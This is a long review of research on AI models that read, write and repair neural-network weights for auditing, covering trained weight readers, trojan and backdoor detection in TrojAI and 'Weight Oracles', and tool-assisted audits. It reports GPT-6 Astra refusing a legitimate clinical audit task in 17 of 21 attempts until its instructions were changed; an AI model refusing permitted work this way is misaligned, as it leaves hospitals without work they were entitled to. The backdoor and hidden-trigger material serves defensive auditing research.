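In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the MIT post's eight experiments by the strength of their evidence, separating outcomes measured over many trials from claims that rest on a few answers. He credits the published logs with making this possible.

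The first group includes the repaired control policy, which steers a car that has to back up before it can jump a ramp. The policy failed in all 256 attempts before Astra's edit and succeeded in all 1,024 afterward. Maier also includes the networks that Astra wrote for video games and Go, and its repair of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. He says this repair kept the model from getting stuck in loops but added no mathematical ability.

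Every experiment in the second group is about reading. The naming results consist of only four correct answers for games and three for shapes. The MIT researchers explain the Breakout answer by saying that the player's weights lie along the bottom row, so the player must be a paddle, which fits Goedecke's account. The networks that draw shapes have a similar giveaway in their last layer, which connects hidden units to pixels and has weights that are already close to pictures. Astra described outlines, although the networks draw filled shapes.

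In another test, the researchers removed the first and last layers of three small language models and asked Astra which human language each had learned. Astra was right in all six attempts, but its confidence was only 48% to 62% with three languages to choose from. With the sycophantic model, Astra failed all four attempts when it had only the weights. Its later success was on only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

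On Maier's sorting, then, the strong evidence is for writing and repairing networks, but an auditor mainly needs to read them. Astra's successful repair of the car's policy doesn't establish how much Astra understood about the original fault, because a repair can override a faulty policy with a new rule. *WeightBench* describes its own tasks of this type that way, with models that "write override circuits".

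One weight-reading result is hard to dismiss as shallow, because it concerns components in the middle of a language model. Astra listed the components that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the measured one in all three small models. Astra used code and a published method, so the result is evidence of skilled analysis more than of an ability to read weights unaided.

### How far the criticism goes

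Astra and Opus 5.5 both fell to chance on the shuffled controls in the game tests, which is the best evidence against the claim that everything comes from memory. However, shuffling also destroys the heatmap, so an auditor that looks only at the first layer would fail in the same way. The controls therefore don't rule out shallow reading.

Another common control also fails to rule out shallow reading. *Same Fix, Different Weights* describes reordering the units within each hidden layer and adjusting their connections to match. The network still computes the same thing, so a faithful reader should give the same answer. The paper reports that this control was close to trivial for Claude. It would also be trivial for anyone using a heatmap, because $n_i$ adds up all 32 units and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

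A better test of depth would leave the first layer alone and change how it connects to the next one. The heatmap would stay the same while the network's behaviour changed, so an auditor that repeated its old answer would show that it hadn't looked past the first layer. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) examines a control that alters the structure across layers, and notes that other follow-up checks used shuffled hidden units and flipped signs.

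The unfamiliar games are better evidence for the defenders. Goworek and colleagues had first trained a Whac-A-Mole network for a hundredth of the time, and three of the nine holes played no part in it. Astra described only the other six and mistook the game for a treasure hunt. It can't have remembered this pattern, which was an accident of one short training run. In a similar case from Ahmed's results, Opus 5.5 was given the same prompt for Japanese characters as for colour photos, yet it recognised that the characters were grey strokes on a dark background. In these cases the observations came from the weights, and only the name came from memory. In the asteroid game, the description was nearly right but the label, "Frogger", was wrong, which suggests that an auditor's description deserves more trust than its label.

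The critics' evidence is also limited. The Turing team tested three new games, three times each. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, including the one with renumbered outputs, and the question in that run invited the name of a well-known collection. Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models, assigned the scores, and no second rater checked them. The Japanese characters may also have looked too much like digits, because Ahmed added a border to the images before standardising their brightness. This put the background at −0.47, which is closer to the usual value for MNIST (−0.42) than to the usual value for this collection (−0.55), and Opus 5.5 used that comparison to choose between the two.

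Ahmed tested Opus 5.5 and not Astra, and says the paper doesn't refute the MIT report. The choice of model probably matters less than the test conditions, because Opus 5.5 named the games as reliably as Astra did. Ahmed acknowledges that following 125,000 weights by hand within a single reply may be impossible for any reader. Also, nobody asked Opus 5.5 to calculate the output for one specific picture, which would have tested directly whether it can trace a network. Ahmed suggests repeating the study with Python. If Opus 5.5 then recognised the satellite photos, its difficulty would have been with the arithmetic and not with understanding networks.

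*WeightBench* offers some evidence against this view. In its ten reading tasks, models may use numerical tools but may not run the network. The tasks include finding the copying components in language models whose input and output layers are missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 across the ten tasks and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. The benchmark rearranges the networks' internal units, so a model can't rely on remembering where a component is in a published network. With only one or two runs per task, the exact scores are uncertain, but they would be hard to explain if the models could read only a network's input and output layers.

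## The view that weight readers must be trained for the task

If Astra and Opus 5.5 learned to read weights as a by-product of other training, as Goworek and colleagues suspect, a network trained only to read weights might do it better. Such a weight reader takes another network's weights as its input, much as an image classifier takes pixels. Its developers collect many trained networks, label each with a fact about it, such as its accuracy or whether someone has poisoned it, and train the reader to predict the labels. They don't need to know which patterns in the weights reveal that fact, because training finds them.

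### Accuracy from 56 numbers

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, asked whether a program could tell how accurate a network is without showing it a single picture. At Google, they trained about 120,000 image classifiers on four collections of pictures. All had the same four layers and 4,970 weights. The researchers varied the learning rate, the starting values, the amount of training data and other settings, so some networks learned their task and many learned almost nothing. They then trained a predictor on half of the networks and tested it on the rest. Their measure of success was

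$R^2 = 1 - \dfrac{\sum_k (a_k - \hat{a}_k)^2}{\sum_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2}$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy of network $k$, $\hat{a}_k$ is the predicted accuracy and $\bar{a}$ is the average. A program that always answers with the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

With all 4,970 weights as input, the best type of predictor scored between 0.970 and 0.989, depending on the pictures. It scored higher, between 0.984 and 0.993, with only 56 summary numbers as input. To get these, Unterthiner and colleagues took the weights and biases of each of the four layers separately and computed seven statistics for each set: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. They suggest that the predictor couldn't compute the quartiles from the raw weights because that requires sorting them.

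The 56 numbers don't show which weight connects which units, so the predictor's output can't be based on what any network computes. The predictor relies on signs of successful training, some of them crude. Among the networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two popular training methods, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in those whose accuracy had stayed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

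The signs partly carry over to other networks. When the predictor ranked networks trained on pictures it had not learned from, its rank correlation with their true accuracy was 0.60 to 0.80. Ignoring ties, this means it put 80% to 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On 216 much larger networks of a different design, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.59, or 64% to 80% of pairs. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that testing a network on some spare pictures would probably predict its accuracy very well. They wanted to learn about training, and chose accuracy because it was convenient to predict.

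### Readers that ignore the order of units

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what the network computes, but a reader that treats their order as meaningful has to learn the same pattern again for each arrangement. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have dealt with this. Early readers, including the Google predictor on raw weights, had no built-in way to avoid this relearning. Later designs restrict the reader's formulas so that reordering the units can't change its answer.

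Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, show how this works with a reader that takes just three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. A formula with a constant, a term for each number and a term for each product of two has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If the answer has to be the same in every order, the three single terms must share one coefficient. The three squares must share another, and all products of two different numbers a third. With the constant, that leaves four:

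$f = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2$

A thousand numbers would still need only four coefficients, so the reader has far fewer values to learn in training. Practical weight readers stack many layers built on this principle. Another design represents the target as a graph, with a node for each unit and a link for each weight, and processes it with a network that treats nodes the same way regardless of their order.

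The example comes from the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid teams to find poisoned networks. One team gave a reader of this kind the raw weights of some small networks. It reached an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.67 for a reader that received only histograms. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned network higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) The arrangement of the weights seems to hold information that histograms lose. But the team tried this in only one round of the competition, because even ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, 10 million in all, needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card.

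According to Han and colleagues, weight readers can predict a network's accuracy, the settings its developers used in training, and the gap between its performance on familiar and new data, and can search a collection for networks that resemble a given one. Most of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized networks. One collection for training readers has 1.7 million three-layer image networks. A collection of vision transformers, a more modern type of image model, has ten pretrained models and 240 networks fine-tuned from them. Researchers who study larger networks usually cover only some of the weights or use models that haven't finished training.

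### What a network has learned to recognise

An auditor wants to know more than a network's accuracy. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, trained a reader to answer the simplest audit question, what a network is for. He took an image model with 1.2 million weights, reset the last 400,000, and retrained them to pick out one kind of object from 999 others. He repeated this 60,000 times, each time with a randomly chosen kind of object. The reader, which had 400 million weights, then had to name the kind of object from the retrained weights.

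At first, the reader's ten best guesses included the right object for 47% of networks it had not seen. Atkinson then added reordered copies of the training networks, up to 400 for each original, so that the reader could learn by example that order doesn't matter. This raised the figure to 86.2%, and the reader's single best guess was right for 71.3% of networks, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

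Two further tests suggest that the reader's accuracy only partly reflected what the networks do. Atkinson trained some networks to recognise two kinds of object instead of one. A reader that could detect what a network recognises should have ranked those two above all others, but it did so for only 1.4% of the networks. For 28.8%, at least one of the two was in its top two. He also moved units in some networks without moving their connections, which scrambles what a network does but leaves the statistics of its weights nearly intact. The reader's accuracy fell as he scrambled more layers, but after one layer it was still far better than chance. So the reader relied partly on the network's structure and partly on statistics that remain when the network no longer works.

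### Learning from poisoned examples

TrojAI and similar competitions gave teams a set of networks labelled clean or poisoned and asked them to classify new ones. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, did this with one of the simplest readers possible. Most of the competition networks began as copies of a published model, so the method subtracts that model's weights and rescales what is left. It then checks how well each weight, on its own, separates the clean networks from the poisoned ones, and keeps the best 1,000. The probability that a network is poisoned is

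$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_{1000}x_{1000} + b)}}$

where the $x$ values are the selected weights and training sets the $v$ values and $b$.

In five of six TrojAI rounds, this reader's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, on networks that often had tens or hundreds of millions of weights. In the other round it was 0.52, and the test networks differed from the training examples in both their general make-up and their triggers. When Huster and colleagues trained on small networks with one kind of trigger and tested on networks with another, a version that sorts each tensor's weights by size still scored between 0.83 and 1.00. An auditor doesn't know whether an unfamiliar model differs from the training examples in ways that would make the reader fail.

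The weight reader also provides no explanation for its results. Huster and colleagues had expected poisoned networks to have larger weights, because such networks must react strongly to a small trigger. But in one round, the average weight sizes of poisoned and clean networks overlapped too much to tell them apart. A classifier given the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, and the researchers had no strong explanation for why.

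Model size may limit this method more than most, because it affects the evidence as well as the amount of computation. Huster and colleagues repeat a conjecture that a network can absorb a trigger without obvious signs if it has spare capacity, but not if it is already full. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis in TrojAI worked best on smaller models for which the teams had reference sets. On large, complex models, the signs of poisoning became statistically insignificant.

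### A language model that takes in weights

*Weight Oracles*, from a team at Oxford, describes a reader that answers questions in words and learns without poisoned examples. The reader is a version of Qwen 2.5 3B, the model used in the experiment described earlier. It reads the weights of tiny language-model-like networks that assign each four-token input to one of ten classes.

A language model normally turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, 2,048 of them in this case, before it does anything else. The Oxford team feeds in rows of weights at that point instead. If $r$ is a row of 8 or 16 weights, its token is

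$t = P\,r + e$

where $P$ is a learned matrix that turns the row into 2,048 numbers, and $e$ is a learned marker for the matrix the row came from. A question in ordinary English follows the rows. Each row takes up one token, whereas written out as text it would take dozens.

The team first tested whether the model could calculate with weights supplied this way. The model had to multiply a matrix by a list of values and pick the largest of the ten results. It did no better than chance for about 2,000 training steps, then its accuracy jumped to about 92%. Without the markers, it never learned the task because it couldn't tell the weights from the values they multiply.

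The next task was a full two-layer block,

$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2 \cdot \text{GELU}(W_1 \cdot h)$

where GELU is a smooth version of the rule that turns negative values into zero. This is the task on which the model stalled at 45% by relying on $h$ alone. When the researchers traced which inputs training was drawing on, they found that $W_1$ and $W_2$ received comparatively little of the signal. The model could learn one multiplication, but it could not learn to chain several together in a single forward pass.

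The team therefore split the work between the language model and ordinary code. To simulate one forward pass of the target, the language model runs five times and does one multiplication each time. The code does everything in between, including the GELU step, the biases and the addition of $h$. With this split, 99.0% of predictions were correct on networks the model had not seen in training.

The paper acknowledges that code could have done the multiplications too. It tested whether a language model can read weights accurately at all. The 99% result is good evidence that it can, but no evidence that the model can work out what a network does, because the code supplies the plan of the computation.

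### Training on harmless defects

For auditing, the Oxford team trained the model again to answer 17 kinds of question about a network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons or how large its attention matrices are. The model trained on about 4,400 networks, which were either normal or had one of several harmless defects. To create the defects, the researchers deleted units, added noise, enlarged some matrices, or trained a network to favour one class whenever a certain token appeared. None of the networks had a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour activated by a trigger.

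The test set had 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. The reader answered 13 of the questions about each network, and the researchers combined the answers into one suspicion score. On backdoors with a trigger in the first position, the AUROC was 0.93, averaged over five runs. At the setting that caught 94% of these backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of the clean networks, which is far too many if most audited models are clean.

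The team then mixed four kinds of backdoor, and the AUROC fell to 0.81. For comparison, they tried two hand-made statistics. One is the overall size of the weights. The other combines the size of the matrices that carry information from one position to another with a measure of how concentrated they are in a single direction. A backdoor triggered from the first position tends to enlarge those matrices.

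| Kind of backdoor | Overall size | Attention statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to look normal on the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in the last position, which mostly bypasses attention | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weak backdoor that works only some of the time | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

A formula that needs no training does slightly better than the reader on the backdoor behind the headline figure of 0.93. The reader does better on the last two rows, where it stays well above chance while the attention statistic drops to about chance. An auditor who doesn't know what an attacker has done should therefore prefer the reader. The exact figures are uncertain, because 50 backdoored networks split evenly among four kinds would leave about a dozen of each.

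The claim that the reader had seen only harmless defects also needs qualifying. One defect in its training set, favouring one class whenever a certain token appears, is very close to a backdoor, and the paper describes it as the closest in the set. Some of the knowledge the reader transferred to backdoors was therefore knowledge of a similar defect.

The reader also seems to have learned to measure the weights more than to work out what they compute. The team tried starting the audit training from the model that could simulate networks, which should have helped if detecting backdoors required working out what a network computes. The AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.974 on backdoors with a trigger in the first position, but it fell from 0.774 to 0.496 on weak backdoors and from 0.81 to 0.73 over the four kinds together. In another test, a simple classifier attached to the reader's early layers reached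 0.88, so most of the signal was available before the model had done much processing of the question. In the hardest case the paper shows, a backdoor had barely changed the weights, and the network got a suspicion score of −56.5, about the same as a typical clean network's −55.5.

The paper also concludes that its reader detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the mechanism. It lists other limits: the targets have about 2,000 weights, and feeding in whole matrices takes too much compute beyond a few million. Every trigger was a single token, and every backdoor led to a single class.

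### Where the labelled examples would come from

All four readers depend on a supply of networks about which someone already knows the answer.

| Reader | Weights in each target | Labelled networks for training | What the label says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unterthiner and colleagues | 4,970 | about 15,000 for each picture collection | accuracy |
| Atkinson | 400,000 retrained | 60,000 | object recognised |
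| Huster and colleagues | often tens or hundreds of millions | about 50 for each architecture | clean or poisoned |
| *Weight Oracles* | about 2,000 | about 4,400 | kind of defect and other properties |

Training target networks for the reader to learn from takes little compute when the networks are toys. The Oxford team made its targets while the reader was training and discarded them afterwards. For a frontier model, even Huster and colleagues' 50 examples would require training the model 50 times and deliberately poisoning some of the copies.

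A developer could fine-tune 50 copies of one finished model much more cheaply than it could train 50 from scratch, and most of the networks in TrojAI were made that way. This is the best reply to the objection. Some researchers already train models to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed a network. But a weight reader trained on such copies learns to recognise changes to that one model. If the fault was in the original, every copy has it, including the ones labelled clean.

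*Position*, a 2026 paper that argues researchers should treat checkpoints as a kind of data, puts the number of unlabelled networks in the millions. Their owners can often say what a model is for and how well it performs, but they can't label a hidden behaviour that nobody has found. Atkinson points out that needing these labels to train a reader is circular, because if we already knew which networks had a property in enough cases, we would hardly need a reader to find it.

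The many checkpoints a developer saves during one training run wouldn't solve this either, because they are too alike. Unterthiner and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier collection, where networks trained with identical settings could end up in both the training and the test set. The variance among such networks in the property the reader had to predict was about a hundredth of the variance in the whole collection, so a reader could have scored well just by recognising which networks shared settings.

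The remaining option is to build networks whose behaviour is known from the start. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a set of rough notes, suggests generating flow charts, training networks to follow them, and teaching a reader to recover the chart from the weights. Researchers have done something like this with networks that a compiler produces from a short program, which gives each network a perfect label. But a compiled network may not look like a trained one, just as the Breakout players that Astra wrote looked nothing like the trained ones. Training a reader on harmless defects also assumes that the examples resemble what it will need to find, and in the Oxford tests this approach worked less well for backdoors that took a different route through the network.

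iter.ca also expects different models to store the same concept in different ways, so that examples from one family would be of little help with another. The evidence mostly supports this. The Google predictor got worse on larger networks of another design, and Reese and colleagues report that detection methods developed for images often failed on language until the teams had put in significant work to adapt them.

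None of this shows that a reader has to be trained for the task. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the games without a set of labelled networks to learn from, and *Weight Oracles* doesn't compare its reader with a general-purpose model on the same targets. It also doesn't test whether a much smaller network, trained on the same defects, would have done as well as a language model with three billion weights.

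## The view that an auditor should calculate and run tests, not read

To find out what a network does, researchers usually load its weights into a program, multiply matrices, run the network on chosen inputs and check whether the results fit their guess. They seldom read through the numbers. On this view, an AI auditor should work the same way. It needs only the skill to decide what to compute and test, not a talent for reading numbers or special training in doing so.

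### What a calculator added

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated reading from calculating. They trained networks to predict whether a patient with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month. The patients were simulated, and Liu and Yang wrote the formula that determined who died, so they knew what each network should have learned. Most of the networks received ten clinical facts, such as age and sex, and ten invented laboratory values between 0 and 10. These values had no medical meaning, so an auditor could not guess their effects from textbooks.

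Some networks learned from data with a planted threshold, which added

$0.9 \cdot \max(0,\ l_3 - 6)$

to the log-odds of death (the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). Here $l_3$ is the third laboratory value, which had no effect until it passed 6. Other networks learned an interaction, in which the risk rose only if the fifth and eighth values were both high. A third group had neither.

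GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as found if it appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. In the first condition, Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In the second, it had a Python calculator loaded with the weights and a function that ran the network. In the third, the calculator had only that function, so Astra could get predictions but could not see the weights.

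Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, in 5 of 6 runs at 1,217 weights, and in 4 of 6 at 3,457. When it failed, it reported that it couldn't carry out the calculation it had planned. Instead it worked out how the prediction changes near one average patient, and assumed that the same slopes held everywhere. The slopes were correct, but they can't reveal an interaction. To measure one, take the network's output $f$ for four combinations of the two laboratory values:

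$C = f(8,8) - f(8,2) - f(2,8) + f(2,2)$

$C$ is about 1.6 for the planted interaction, but exactly 0 for any formula made only of slopes, such as $a + b\,l_5 + c\,l_8$, because all the terms cancel.

With the calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks that had none. A typical run took 13 minutes, where runs without tools had taken 23 to 62. Taking the weights away made no measurable difference:

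| What Astra had | Relationships found, 3,457 weights | Relationships found, 38,401 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Calculator with weights and predictions | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Three other OpenAI models were about as accurate as Astra once they had the calculator, although the weakest needed roughly twice as many steps.

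Astra could actually read the smallest networks. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of those units, which changes the weights but not the predictions. Astra still reported the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. It could no longer do this kind of reading when networks reached a few thousand weights.

Weights may still help an auditor who has a computer. Astra could run the network in both calculator conditions, so the study doesn't show what an auditor could achieve with code and weights without running it. The networks were also easy to test. They had at most 20 inputs and responded smoothly, and the threshold affected every patient whose third laboratory value was above 6, about 40% of patients. A few thousand well-chosen queries will reveal an effect that common, but they could easily miss one that depends on a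 single phrase among all the text a language model might receive.

### Deaths missing from the records

Liu and Yang also set Astra a problem closer to a real audit. They trained a network of 209 weights on records in which deaths were under-reported among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. This mimics what happens when families take dying relatives home and the hospital never records the death. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk of death, and Astra had to say which patients, if any, received predictions that didn't fit their other characteristics.

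At first, Astra refused in 17 of 21 attempts at this task and a related repair task, arguing that the question had no unique answer because nobody had specified what the predictions should be compared with. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a hospital. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph to the instructions telling Astra to choose the most defensible option, name it and carry on. Astra did not refuse in any of 24 further attempts. An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have recorded that Astra couldn't do these tasks, when the problem was mostly the wording of the instructions.

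Even with the new instructions, Astra found the group in only two of three runs when it had no tools, and put the age boundary at 70. With the calculator, it found the group in all six runs and placed the boundary almost exactly. It created an artificial population, fitted a formula in which each characteristic has a separate effect, and looked for patients whose predictions departed from that formula. It needed only predictions for this, so a hospital could run such an audit without asking the vendor for the weights.

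On a matching network trained on complete records, Astra raised one false alarm in six runs with the calculator. A short script with no language model raised none and found the women farmers in under a second, though it also put the boundary at 70. But Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what sort of group to look for, while Astra had to design its own search.

Repairing the network requires the weights, and Astra did worst at this task. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds for the affected women by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. The network's output can't jump at the 65th birthday, so patients just above and just below that age must receive nearly the same change, $c$. The error is then $1.6 - c$ for the patient who needs the repair and $c$ for the one who doesn't, and the larger of the two is smallest when $c = 0.8$. In all three runs without tools or a stated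 tolerance, Astra therefore added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds. This minimised the worst error but left the gap between the affected women and everyone else unchanged. With the calculator and a tolerance, Astra came close to the target for the women, but it also shifted other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.13 for a scripted repair.

### Checking a network against written rules

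Hospitals sometimes know exactly what a network should do. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network had to pass a request to automated planning or send it to a physicist, and four written rules set the right answer. One rule sent a request to the physicist if its dose limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.

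Nusrat and Nusrat planted faults through the training data. For some networks, one rule applied only alongside another in that data, so the network never learned to apply it alone. In others, the spinal-cord rule took effect at a radiation dose 3 gray too high. A third group had a hidden trigger that made them approve certain faulty requests if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and each network's weights (between 433 and 4,801 numbers) and had no tools.

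| Method | Ignored rules and late thresholds | Hidden triggers | Healthy networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reads the weights | 15 of 15 found | 1 of 3 found | 2 of 5 cleared, 1 more tentatively | minutes to tens of minutes each |
| Opus 5.5 tries up to 150 requests, without weights | 5 of 5 found | 1 of 3 found | 1 of 1 cleared | 2 to 3 minutes each |
| A script compares the network with the rules | 15 of 15 found | 3 of 3 found | 3 of 3 cleared | 0.4 seconds for all 21 |

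The first row is much better than Astra's results without tools would suggest. One reason is that Opus 5.5 already had the rules and only needed to find the broken one. Another is that the faults were visible near the input. When a network ignores a rule, its first-layer weights on that rule's inputs are weak, and the calculation behind Goedecke's heatmaps was enough to identify all 20 networks with this fault. For the late thresholds, Nusrat and Nusrat used the point at which a hidden unit switches on. In the networks with late thresholds, the earliest unit that compared the cord limit with the achievable dose switched on at a shortfall of 2.5 to 2.7 gray, compared with 0.03 or less in the other networks.

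Opus 5.5 was much worse than the script at clearing networks that had nothing wrong with them. Of these five networks, it reached no verdict on one. On another, it reported a nonexistent fault after the researchers forced it to answer, and its "repair" made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. This matters because a hospital needs an auditor's all-clear at least as much as its warnings.

The weights did help with repairs. Opus 5.5 fixed all 16 of the faults it had found, typically by changing three numbers, few enough for a physicist to check by hand. Retraining the network on correctly labelled requests also worked and took seconds, but it changed nearly every weight. Some of the small repairs were fragile because Opus 5.5 had written weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit number format that many systems use to run networks quickly. In that format, most of the networks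 with such weights sent every request to automated planning, including those that a physicist should have seen.

The script worked because someone could write the four rules as code. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose language model, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a fault and where to look for it. An auditor that can design its own tests is most useful in that situation.

### Which MIT experiments used code

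*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra different kinds of access in different experiments. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026), Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, sorted the experiments by what Astra was allowed to do. He found that Astra worked from raw numbers alone only in the tests with the games, the shapes and the car. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python, and in the best-known one it could also run the model.

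Honnibal compares this to a magician who repeats a trick by a different method each time, so that each repetition seems to disprove the audience's last explanation. He argues that writing a small network from scratch and repairing a large one by the same technique would suggest a deep understanding of weights, but Astra used a different technique for each. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, agrees that the two techniques should be treated separately. The objection is to how the MIT researchers presented the results, and the experiments with code are arguably more useful to an auditor.

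One of them concerns the parts that copy earlier text. A language model's attention step has several units called heads, each of which passes on information from earlier positions in the text. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the c". A copying head finds what followed "the c" earlier and makes "a" more likely to come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called these induction heads and explained how two heads in successive layers produce this copying. The earlier head marks each position with the character before it, and the later head finds a mark that matches the current character.

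Researchers can look for this arrangement without running the model. Each head has four matrices, which combine into two products:

$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$

The first determines where the head looks, and the second determines what it passes on. To see whether head 1 supplies what head 2 searches for, multiply the second product of head 1 by the first product of head 2, and compare the size of the result with the sizes of the two factors:

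$s = \dfrac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$

A high score means that the later head is sensitive to what the earlier one writes. Astra used this published method to produce exact lists of the copying heads in three models. Each had 7.2 million weights, about 300 times as many as the largest network Astra had identified from raw numbers. Astra had to know which matrices to multiply, but code can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second.

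Astra could not find the sycophantic model with only code and the weights. Honnibal's table shows that it already had Python when it failed to tell apart two copies of Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million weights. It succeeded later, after the researchers let it run the models on up to 16 texts and see the attention patterns, but not the replies. The experiment is small, but it fits Liu and Yang's finding that a computer helps an auditor mainly by letting it try things out. An auditor can search for a copying head because its structure is known, but nobody has published an equivalent structure for flattery.

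### Diagnosing a model that repeats itself

The most detailed record of Astra working as a researcher is the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. The model correctly answered only 7.9% of the problems on the MATH-500 test. Most of its answers repeated the same few lines until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Astra had a strong hint. The prompt named looping as a possible problem, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, and the model's own documentation warns about it. Astra still had to confirm it. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, 85 of the first 96 answers it looked at had hit the limit. Next it had to find out what happens inside the model during a loop. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the steps from the published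 logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned normally, and the other got stuck in a loop.
2. It ran all eight through the model and recorded the activations at one layer, a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. It averaged the lists for the looping texts and subtracted the average for the normal ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the "loop direction" $u$, the way the activations shift when the model loops.
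3. It examined the layers that write to this list. Each hidden unit $j$ adds a fixed column of 1,024 weights, $w_j$, multiplied by the unit's activation. The amount $u^{\top} w_j$ tells how far the unit pushes the model towards looping.
4. It changed the columns by the rule

$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top} w_j)\,u$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer pushes towards looping. With $\alpha = 6$, it pushes in the opposite direction five times as hard as it originally did.

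Astra then tested its explanation. The unedited model answered about 9% of practice problems correctly. Changing every column in two layers with $\alpha = 1$ raised this to 33%, and $\alpha = 3$ raised it to 48%. When Astra applied the edit along a random direction instead, the score was 12.5%. This comparison makes the diagnosis convincing because it shows that the particular direction matters. An auditor that only reads weights can't test its explanation this way.

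The final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping. It changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The score on MATH-500 rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. On Gemma 3, which seldom loops, Astra raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

Astra relied heavily on running the model. It had a budget of 50 forward passes, but each processed a whole batch of problems or texts, so the number understates the computation. It finished the edit after about ten hours and used the last 17 passes to retest it. A larger budget didn't reliably help. Maier reports that with a budget of 25, the score on MATH-500 reached only 14.1%, and the model followed instructions less well than after an attempt with a budget of 10. The MIT researchers made only one attempt per budget, so nobody knows how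 much of the best result was luck. Maier also notes that they didn't compare the edit with remedies that need less computation, such as changing the settings that control how the model picks its next token.

### Eight hours of trial and error

Astra took 15 minutes to find the loop direction, then about eight hours and 28 passes to decide which columns to change and by how much. Barry realised that the second task is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which a solver finds the best values that satisfy linear conditions.

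The edit adds a multiple of $u$ to the activations at every token. If $h_t$ is the list of hidden-unit activations at token $t$, and $v_j$ is the change for column $j$, that multiple is $v \cdot h_t$. Barry marked tokens from deep inside loops and tokens from well before any loop began, then asked the solver to

minimise $\sum_j |v_j|$

subject to $v \cdot h_t \le -\delta$ for looping tokens and $|v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon$ for normal ones.

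The edit should push looping tokens away from the loop by at least $\delta$, leave normal tokens almost untouched, and change as little as possible. No solution meets every condition, so the solver adds a penalty for each one it breaks. Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to set most of them to zero, so the solver also chooses which columns to change. Each solution takes about a minute to compute.

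| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 in Barry's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's loop direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
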